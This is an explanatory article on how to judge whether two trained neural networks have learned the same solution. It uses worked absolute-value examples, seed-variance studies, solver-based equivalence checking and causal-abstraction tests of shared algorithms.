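# Same behaviour, same algorithm, same parameters: when two trained neural networks have learned the same solution

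## When do two trained networks count as the same solution?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure starts them at random values and changes them in small steps until the network does its task well. Two training runs on the same data rarely end with the same parameters, even when both networks do the task equally well, which leaves open whether they have learned the same thing. They may produce the same answers by different methods, or implement the same method with different parameters.

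People who compare networks with each other, or with brains, often face this question but seldom say which kind of sameness they mean. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) asks "what is a solution?" and notes that researchers rarely discuss precise definitions of "solution" or "mechanism".

### Parameters, loss and random seeds

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write a network as f(θ, x), where θ is the full list of parameter values and x is an input. For a fixed θ, f is the function from inputs to outputs that the network computes. Changing θ usually changes this function, but modern networks have so many parameters that large sets of parameter settings give identical outputs.

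The training loss measures, as a single number, how far the outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. A common choice is the mean squared error, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where n is the number of training examples and yᵢ is the desired output for example xᵢ. From here on, a solution is any setting of θ with a low training loss. The loss covers only the training examples, so a solution can still be badly wrong on other inputs.

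Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for finding a solution. At each step it takes a small random batch of examples, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ), where ∇L is the list of slopes and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the random starting values and the random order of the batches. Training with a different seed therefore takes a different path and usually stops at a different θ.

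In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues studied how much solutions vary by training 50 networks on each of four tasks from separate random starts. They repeated this under varied conditions, for a total of 3,400 networks, and stopped each run shortly after it reached a loss threshold set for its task. The networks for a task therefore had comparable losses, so any remaining differences between them were not in how well they fitted the training data.

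### Behaviour, algorithm, parameters

Two trained networks are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, exactly or within a stated tolerance. They are algorithmically equivalent when they compute their outputs from the same intermediate quantities, combined in the same way. They are parametrically equivalent when their weights are the same or can be made the same by applying a symmetry. A symmetry is a change to the weights, such as reordering the hidden units, that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input.

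Two networks with the same architecture and identical parameters compute the same internal values on every input, so they run the same algorithm. Two networks that run the same algorithm with the same constants give the same outputs. The constants must match because an algorithm may leave some numbers free. For example, "double the input and add k" describes one method, but its output depends on k. However, networks can give the same outputs using different algorithms, and they can run the same algorithm with different weights.

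Computer science has a close precedent in *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (Yanofsky, 2010), which arranges ordinary software in a chain, Programs → Algorithms → Functions. Many programs can implement one algorithm, and many algorithms can compute one function. For example, two programs for mergesort, a standard method of sorting a list, can differ line by line but implement the same algorithm. Quicksort is a different algorithm that computes the same function, since both methods turn any list into the same sorted list. The chain describes neural networks fairly well if "program" is replaced with "parameter setting". One difference is that Yanofsky only groups programs that already compute the same function, so each of his algorithms includes specific values for its constants.

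"Same algorithm" is the least precise of the three criteria. Yanofsky concedes that deciding when two programs express the same algorithm is subjective, and he describes a range from counting every program as its own algorithm to counting all programs for a given function as one. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) goes further, giving cases where people can reasonably disagree and arguing that the answer may depend on what the algorithm is for. Anyone who claims that two networks share an algorithm should therefore state which differences they chose to ignore.

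A related worry is that a network's parameters may not determine a single algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who found a many-to-many relationship between circuits (the working parts of a network) and interpretations (human accounts of what those parts compute). One circuit can thus fit several accounts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify *the* algorithm of a network. Identical parameters still imply the same algorithm, though, because any account that fits a network also fits an exact copy of it.

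### Four small networks and the absolute value

A network small enough to check by hand shows all of this. It takes one number x and returns

y = c·x + Σ aᵢ·relu(wᵢ·x).

The rectified linear unit, relu, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight w, applies relu, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight a. The term c·x is a direct path from input to output. The target is the absolute value |x|.

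| Network | c | Hidden units (w, a) | Formula | At x = 3 | At x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | relu(x) + relu(−x) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| A′ | 0 | (2, ½) and (−1, 1) | ½·relu(2x) + relu(−x) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| B | −1 | (1, 2) | −x + 2·relu(x) | −3 + 6 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| C | 1 | none | x | 3 | −3 |

All four fit in the same architecture, which has two hidden units and five parameters. B has one idle unit, with both its weights at zero, and C has two such units.

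A and A′ use the same algorithm. Each takes the part of x above zero and the part below zero, makes both positive, and adds them. They differ only in the first unit, where A′ doubles the incoming weight and halves the outgoing one. Zhao and colleagues list this rescaling among the standard symmetries. Because relu(g·z) = g·relu(z) for any positive g, multiplying the weight into a relu unit by g and dividing the weight out of it by g leaves the output unchanged. Here g is 2, but g = 100 would also work, giving the pair (100, 0.01). A therefore has infinitely many parametric variants, which are settings that carry out the same algorithm with different values. The parameters of A and A′ differ as raw lists of numbers but match after rescaling, so anyone claiming that two networks have "the same parameters" needs to specify which symmetries they allow.

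The hidden activations of A and A′ also differ. At x = 3 the first hidden unit outputs 3 in A and 6 in A′. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) makes the general point that parameter settings with the same function can have different hidden activations. Saying that A and A′ share an algorithm means treating 3 and 6 as the same quantity in different units, like a length in feet and in metres. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) take the same view in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, where they say that rescaling, rotating or reordering neurons changes how single neurons respond but not the algorithm.

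B computes |x| differently. It starts with −x, which is already right for negative inputs, and corrects the positive ones by adding 2x. No unit in it isolates the negative part of x. The identity relu(−x) = relu(x) − x turns A's formula into B's, which proves that the two agree on every input. That doesn't make them the same algorithm, since mergesort and quicksort also agree on every input. A and B differ in their intermediate steps, as a crude experiment shows. If the first hidden unit is deleted from each network, A and A′ return 0 at x = 3, while B returns −3.

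Farrugia-Roberts defines the functional equivalence class of a parameter setting as the set of all settings that implement the same input–output function. A, A′ and B are all in the same class. Grouping by function alone therefore treats the small change from A to A′ the same as the larger change from A to B, so the algorithm needs its own level.

A claim that two networks behave the same must specify the inputs. C computes y = x, which is wrong for every negative input. But if the training examples are x = 1, 2 and 3, C has zero loss and is as good a solution as the others, and on positive inputs it is behaviourally equivalent to them. If the test inputs are 3 and −3, its mean squared error is (0² + 6²)/2 = 18.

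Changing a constant can change a network's behaviour without changing its method. Network A computes p·relu(x) + q·relu(−x) with p = q = 1. If q is −1 instead, the result is x, which is the function of network C. This altered version of A matches C on every input but still splits x into two parts, which C never does.

### Marr's levels and the recurrent-network scheme

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) described another set of three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds because the rules shoppers expect of a bill, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods doesn't matter, together define addition. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child who adds from right to left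 may use the same algorithm as the register, even though the register runs it on wires and transistors.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply this framework to the systems behind chatbots, with the training objective at the top level and the weights and units at the bottom. Their levels resemble the division into behaviour, algorithm and parameters, but the match at the top and bottom levels is less exact than it first appears.

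Marr's top level concerns a problem and its justification, whereas behavioural equivalence only compares outputs. If A and C are trained on positive numbers with the same loss, they have the same problem to solve, in the sense of Ku and colleagues, even though their outputs disagree at −3. Marr's bottom level is hardware. Networks can have identical parameters on different hardware, as when A's five numbers are copied to a phone and a server, or different parameters on the same hardware, as when A and A′ run on one laptop. Weights sit somewhere between algorithm and hardware. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has a place for them in an earlier, four-level version of the scheme, where the extra level is the one at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) does something similar by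 widening the bottom level to cover implementation in software.

The word "algorithm" can mean either the method that trains a network or the computation the trained network performs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that some applications of Marr's levels to machine learning describe the learning process, which puts the training method at the algorithmic level. In comparing A with B, "algorithm" means what the trained network does to x, so SGD could have trained both networks even if their algorithms differ.

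Marr's scheme is a guide to explaining one system and offers little guidance on when two systems match, but it can help settle disputes about matching. Earlier analyses disagreed about whether networks that learn addition with wrap-around, like hours on a clock, all learn the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction. It argues that the networks share an "abstract algorithm", which it places at Marr's *computational* level, above their differing circuits. Under the definitions used here, that is a claim about algorithms at a coarse grain, and a reader with a stricter standard for sameness could accept every measurement and still count several algorithms.

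The scheme of Huang and colleagues is closer in purpose, since they built it to compare networks. Its levels are behaviour, dynamics and weights, and it applies to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their internal state back in at each step. To compare behaviour, they give the networks longer sequences or longer delays than in training and take the standard deviation of the resulting losses. This test is weaker than behavioural equivalence, because two networks that make different mistakes of equal average size count as alike. To compare dynamics, they fit to each network a linear rule that predicts its next internal state, then measure how far apart two such rules remain after the best rotation or reflection. The result is a degree of similarity, which is good evidence about the algorithm but doesn't define when two algorithms are the same. The measure also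 can't be applied to a one-step network like A, which has no dynamics.

The study measures the difference between two networks' weights as the smallest value of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all reorderings P of the units, where W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of connections among the hidden units and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Reordering the units therefore doesn't affect this distance, but other symmetries do. The networks use tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit doesn't change the function a network computes, but the distance between the original and altered networks is generally greater than zero. Even with these rough measures, harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike.

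### Why the weights matter at all

A and A′ compute absolute values in the same way, but their different weights matter if training continues, because the slopes that SGD follows depend on the weights. Suppose that training resumes with a new target that calls for a larger output at x = 3. The slope for the first unit's outgoing weight is proportional to that unit's activation, which is 3 in A and 6 in A′, so a single step moves this weight twice as far in A′. After that step the two networks no longer compute the same function.

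## When do two networks behave the same?

There are four standards for saying that two networks behave the same, and the strength of each depends on which inputs it covers. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two networks, and let d(x) = ‖f(θ₁, x) − f(θ₂, x)‖ be the distance between their outputs on input x. The tolerances are ε and δ, and setting both to zero requires an exact match.

1. Equal loss: |L(θ₁) − L(θ₂)| ≤ ε.
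2. Equal outputs on the training set: d(xᵢ) ≤ ε for every training example xᵢ.
3. Equal outputs over the input distribution: P(d(x) > ε) ≤ δ when x comes from the distribution D, which describes how often each input turns up.
4. Equal outputs on every possible input: d(x) ≤ ε for every x in X, the set of all inputs the networks accept.

Equal loss is the weakest standard. If the desired output is 3, a network that returns 2 and a network that returns 4 have the same squared error. Equal outputs on the training set rule this out, but the networks can still differ on all other inputs. Networks with equal outputs over D can still disagree on rare inputs. Networks A and C from the |x| example meet the first three standards when all the data are positive, but they fail the last if X includes a negative number.

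When outputs only have to match within a tolerance ε, two networks can each match a third without matching each other. If ε is 1 and three networks return 0, 0.9 and 1.8 on some input, the second matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues note in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) that approximate "equivalences" can fail in this way. One alternative for classifiers is to compare only the top-scoring label. Scores of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) then count as the same answer, and two networks that each match a third also match each other.

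Language models give a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers often compare whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q), is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, averaged it over tokens for models that differed only in random seed. Larger models diverged and then grew more alike again late in training, but smaller models never grew more alike again. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words.

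### Equal accuracy can hide disagreement

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is even coarser than most losses. Here two networks, P and Q, answer five yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Correct answer | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes |

P and Q both score 60%, but they agree only on question 3. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) illustrate the problem with the same figures, 60% accuracy and 20% overlap, in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. Two networks that each have accuracy a can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2(1 − a) of the inputs. This limit is 80% for P and Q, which reach it, but only 2% for two networks that are each 99% accurate.

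Real networks usually stay well inside this limit. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with five seeds per task (fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower task). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.1% and pairs of runs agreed on 94.8% of answers. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68.4% and pairs agreed on 79.1% of answers.

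A small test set can also make networks look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, a language model from Google. For the smaller size, the standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole input distribution was 0.21. Most of the spread therefore came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger size, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

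### Networks that match in training and differ elsewhere

The best-known demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI examples, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of labels on average.

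McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. When the shortcut gave the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but differed greatly on sentences where the shortcut fails.

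*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the problem was widespread and named it. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Some of these networks fail where others don't, and the usual held-out test doesn't show which ones will. If the training data instead reward a bad shortcut, every run should learn it and fail in the same way.

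Fifty image classifiers that differed only in random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. Pairs of networks disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet images from 113 classes, but on 50.9% of images from the same classes in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in varied settings. Ten classifiers of eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on their standard test.

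Both studies predate today's language models, but the pattern has reappeared. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, using six seeds. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out data from the training source. They differed by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, and the seed that scored best on the familiar data scored worst on it. All runs started from the same weights, so the differences came from later randomness, such as the order of the data. With an 8-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on more, and more varied, data reduced the seed's effect on gaps between demographic groups but did not eliminate it.

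Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested many more seeds on a much smaller model. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to compute angles between pairs of cities, using pairs where both cities were in the Americas or both were elsewhere. On pairs that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Networks that failed on the mixed pairs fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that succeeded.

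There is less evidence for larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares seeds for a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Two seeds had average scores of 76.2 and 68.7, and the model failed to produce the requested answer line 10% of the time with one seed and 41% with the other. Both reasoned entirely in Greek, so the seed affected some behaviours but not others. This is good evidence that seeds matter at that size, but it doesn't show that the runs first matched on familiar data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that such comparisons are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive.

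### Checking every input with a solver

For small networks, a solver can cover every possible input, which no test set can do. Eleftheriadis and colleagues write both networks as one list of constraints. Each hidden unit contributes an equation for its weighted sum z and a rule for its output h. For relu, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. Both networks receive the same input x, and a final constraint requires their outputs to differ, or to differ by at least ε.

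An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy such a list. If it finds some, they include an input on which the networks disagree. Given A and C, for example, it could return x = −1. If it proves that none exist, the two networks are equivalent on every input in X.

The difficulty comes from the "either … or" in the relu rule. With n relu units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is more than a thousand trillion for 50 units. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove that deciding whether two relu networks always choose the same label is coNP-complete. Earlier work had proved the same for equality within ε. Roughly, anyone can confirm a disagreement by running both networks on one input, but no known method can always prove in reasonable time that the networks never disagree.

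Timings from Eleftheriadis and colleagues show this asymmetry. For two classifiers of handwritten digits with roughly 159,000 and 199,000 parameters, the solver needed 45 seconds to find an input for which their outputs weren't exactly equal. They also copied a digit classifier with only 7,960 parameters and slightly changed two of its weights. The solver couldn't determine within ten minutes whether the copy was equivalent to the original, even with generous tolerances.

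Teuber and colleagues get further by tracking a bound on the difference between two networks layer by layer. The difference starts at zero, because both networks receive the same input, and grows slowly if their corresponding weights are close. This makes the method well suited to comparing a network with a pruned copy, which has some of the weights removed. For pruned networks that classify particle jets, their tool had a median speed-up of more than 300 times over a leading general-purpose verifier. The method is much less suited to networks trained from different seeds, because their corresponding weights are rarely close. Even reordering the hidden units of one network can make the corresponding weights very different.

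The size limits remain severe. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit for tools that verify a network as software at 64 to 512 neurons. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 12 billion parameters in under six minutes, but these compare two implementations of the same model rather than two separately trained networks.

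For large networks, the remaining option is to sample inputs. One clear disagreement disproves exact equivalence, while agreement on every sample only limits how common disagreement can be. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws from D is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so 3,000 draws without a disagreement imply, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. The bound applies only to D, so testing A and C on a million positive inputs would not reveal that they differ on other inputs.

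### Treating equivalent parameters as one class

Statistical theory can work directly with functional equivalence classes, the groups of parameter settings that compute the same function. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, define a behaviour map β that sends each parameter setting θ to the behaviour it produces, typically the output probabilities for every input. The class for a behaviour k is Fₖ = {θ : β(θ) = k}. Every member of a class has the same loss on any dataset, because the loss depends only on outputs. Members must match exactly, because matching within a tolerance wouldn't divide settings into separate groups. The only exception is that differences on inputs with probability zero can be ignored.

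PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees about how well a network drawn at random from a distribution over parameter settings will do on new data. It compares a prior P, fixed before training, with a posterior Q, chosen after seeing the data. The guarantee weakens as KL(Q‖P) grows. Honavar and colleagues split this quantity exactly into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(π_Q‖π_P) + E[KL(Q(·|k)‖P(·|k))].

Here π_Q and π_P are the probabilities that Q and P give to each behaviour, and E is the average over behaviours k drawn from π_Q. The left-hand part is the penalty for choosing a behaviour, and the right-hand part is the penalty for favouring some parameter settings over others that behave identically.

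Suppose there are four settings, two for each of two behaviours, and P gives each setting a probability of ¼. If Q puts all its probability on one setting, KL(Q‖P) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One bit is for choosing the behaviour and one is for choosing between its two settings. If Q instead spreads its probability evenly over both settings of that behaviour, the predictions stay the same and KL(Q‖P) falls to 1 bit. Honavar and colleagues prove that the behaviour part is always the lowest KL divergence from P that any posterior can have while giving behaviours the same probabilities as Q.

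It doesn't matter which network in a class we use for prediction, as long as its weights stay fixed. But networks in the same class can use different algorithms, as the |x| example showed, and may respond differently to further training.

### What can behaviour reveal about the algorithm?

If two networks give different outputs on a new input, they are different solutions, however well they matched in training. They must differ in their algorithm or in its constants, but behaviour alone may not show which. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the fine-tuned BERTs that did relatively well on the word-overlap part of HANS as using syntax, and the rest as nearly ignoring word order. That would be a difference in algorithm, but scores spread between 0% and 66.2% could also come from networks that share one method and weight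 word overlap and word order differently.

Even if a solver proves that two networks agree on every input, they may use different algorithms. Agreement on a finite test is weaker evidence still, because the networks may also differ on untested inputs. That possibility matters in the argument about aligned and deceptive models.

Yang and Park's experiments show that networks with similar outputs can still differ greatly in how well they learn from fine-tuning. They trained two of their weak networks to copy a strong network's next-token probabilities on the pretraining text. Agreement on the most likely token rose from 81% to between 83% and 84%, but accuracy on the mixed-region questions after fine-tuning stayed at 0.07. When they trained the weak networks to copy the strong network's internal activations instead, and continued this during fine-tuning, accuracy reached 0.28 and 0.27. Copying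 activations also helped in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The output-copying test was imperfect because the networks still disagreed on about one token in six.

Networks whose behaviour agrees more closely can still differ inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares seeds of Pythia-14M, a smaller model in the same family, on working out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence. This ability developed in much the same way across seeds, but the most important attention heads (components that move information between words) were in different layers. The networks may run the same algorithm in different places or run different algorithms, and their outputs alone can't show which.

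## What makes two networks run the same algorithm, and can it be tested?

If two networks give the same answers, we can only find out whether they use the same algorithm by looking inside them. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, meaning they behave the same on every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. To judge strong equivalence, we need a rule for when two procedures count as the same algorithm, and computer scientists haven't agreed on one even for ordinary programs, whose steps we can read.

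### Why one definition doesn't fit every purpose

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no equivalence relation on programs can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 21 and 6 become 15 and 6, then 9 and 6, then 3 and 6, then 3 and 3. The usual modern version takes remainders instead. Dividing 21 by 6 leaves 3, and dividing 6 by 3 leaves 0, so the answer is 3. Most mathematicians call both versions "the Euclidean algorithm", although the subtraction version is slower and suits a child who hasn't learned to divide.

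Translating both versions into a very basic language doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm, because the choice of language can remove the difference between them. On a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer, with numbers written as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions become the same program.

Whether two programs count as running the same algorithm also depends on why we are comparing them. Suppose one program computes g, another computes f, and we want f(g(x)). We can compute all of g(x), store it and then run f, which is fast but needs a lot of memory. Or we can recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. The difference is an implementation detail for someone with a fast computer and plenty of memory, but someone with tight limits on either speed or memory would call these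 different algorithms.

Even one person with one purpose can judge sameness inconsistently. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing a "pivot" element and splitting the rest into smaller and larger elements. Some versions use the median of three elements as the first pivot. Going from three elements to five, or from five to seven, hardly seems to change the algorithm. But if this continues until the median covers the whole list, finding the pivot is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the method quicksort. These judgments don't form an equivalence relation, which requires that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Matching outputs within a tolerance fails for the same reason, because small differences can add up to more than the tolerance.

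One response is to pick a strict definition and accept its consequences. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, records of the steps a program goes through. Under this definition, two differently written programs for the identity function on true/false values express the same algorithm. For a neural network, the obvious trace is the list of activations on each input. Networks A and A′ from the |x| example would then run different algorithms, because their first hidden units output 3 and 6 at x = 3. Treating them as the same requires a rule for matching the quantities in one network with those in the other.

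### Swapping activations to test a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction provides such a rule. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation. The system must give the right outputs and also respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. The test has four steps when applied to a neural network.

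1. Propose an algorithm and name its intermediate variables. For |x|, let P be the positive part of x, max(x, 0), let N be the negative part, max(−x, 0), and let y = P + N.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network. In network A, P corresponds to the first hidden unit and N to the second.
3. Run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input. Then run it on the base input again, but replace the activation that stands for P with its value from the source run.
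4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

With x = −3 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the algorithm keeps N = 3 from the base and takes P = 5 from the source, so it predicts an output of 8.

| System | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed algorithm | 5 + 3 | 8 |
| Network A | relu(5) + relu(3) | 8 |
| Network A′ | ½·relu(10) + relu(3) | 8 |
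| Network B | 3 + 2·relu(5) | 13 |

All three networks return 3 for the base input without intervention. The swap separates them because it creates a state that no ordinary input can produce, in which the positive and negative parts are both above zero. Deleting the relu(x) unit is a similar test, except that it sets P to zero instead of copying it from another input. At x = 3, the algorithm predicts that this deletion will give 0, which was the result in A, while B gave −3. B does pass the swap test for a different algorithm, "start with −x and add twice the positive part", which predicts 13.

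Repeating the swap for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues write the exact requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, Run computes every value in a system, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. For A′, τ halves the first unit's activation to get P. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as intervening on the algorithm.

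A stricter version, constructive abstraction, also requires each variable to have its own group of one or more units, with no unit in two groups. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a relu network with four inputs in which two units compute relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁). Together they stand for one yes-or-no variable, "x₁ equals x₂", which is true when the two activations are equal.

Two networks can then count as running the same algorithm if one algorithm passes the test in both. This criterion is informative only if the algorithm is specified in enough detail. An algorithm with no intermediate variables passes in every network that gives the right outputs, so in that case the test shows only behavioural equivalence.

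### The choice of map can change the result

Large networks often spread a variable over many units, so swapping single units can miss it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, distributed alignment search. An invertible function φ, called an alignment map, turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, converts back with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. Most studies use a rotation for φ, and so assume that the network stores each variable along straight directions in activation space.

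More flexible maps can change the result even for |x|. In network B, let s = −x be the value on the direct path and h = relu(x) be the hidden activation, so that y = s + 2h. The invertible linear change of coordinates P = h, N = s + h turns this into y = N + P, as in network A's algorithm. Repeating the swap with base −3 and source 5 keeps N = 3 and sets P = 5. Converting back gives h = 5 and s = −2, so B returns −2 + 10 = 8.

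B therefore fails the test for A's algorithm if each variable must sit in its own part of the network, but passes if any invertible linear map is allowed. Both results are correct because the tests use different standards of sameness, much as the two versions of Euclid's method are the same to a mathematician but different to a programmer counting steps. Anyone who claims that two networks share an algorithm should therefore specify the kind of map allowed as well as the algorithm.

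### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

For most of what a language model does, nobody can write down a plausible algorithm to test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to compare two models that doesn't require such an algorithm. In their terms, an "interpretation" is an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and an "implementation" is any model that fits it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if and only if they have the same implementations.

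Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so the Congruity procedure uses a sample. It changes or removes components of each network that play no part in the task, which should produce variants that still run the original algorithm. It then checks whether a network's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can predict each from the other. If the two networks run the same algorithm, a network's activations shouldn't be reliably closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network.

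Each of the n rounds has two such comparisons, one starting from each network. If s is the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant is at least as close, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. With ten rounds, and so 20 comparisons, the score is 1 if s is 10, 0.5 if s is 15, and 0 if s is 20.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six methods as transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Four methods sort the list and check the result, while the other two count to find duplicates. Networks with the same method had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The intermediate score is reasonable because the sorting methods differ in ways such as using ascending or descending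 order, which Blass and colleagues say people can disagree about.

They then tested trained language models on indirect object identification. If a sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and then that John handed a drink to someone, the model should fill in "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use one circuit for this and that Pythia models use another. The congruity scores were consistent with this. With ten variants per model and 200 sentences, they averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. The exceptions were Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which scored higher than expected with one GPT-2 model each. Sun and Toneva could only suggest a possible reason.

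In a third experiment, they compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its method for naming parts of speech. The score over all tokens was 0.48. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mainly on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions. This experiment provides weaker evidence than the other two because there was no known answer to check the scores against.

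Congruity doesn't require naming the algorithm, but it still requires some interpretation, because someone must first identify which components are unimportant. Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to do this for the John-and-Mary task. Misidentifying these components could produce variants that run a different algorithm from the original.

Their mathematical guarantees connect the similarity of activations to the similarity of interpretations. Let d_interp be the distance between the two sets of implementations, measured as the farthest that any member of one set lies from the nearest member of the other. Let d_repr be the distance between the two networks' activations. Under several assumptions,

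d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

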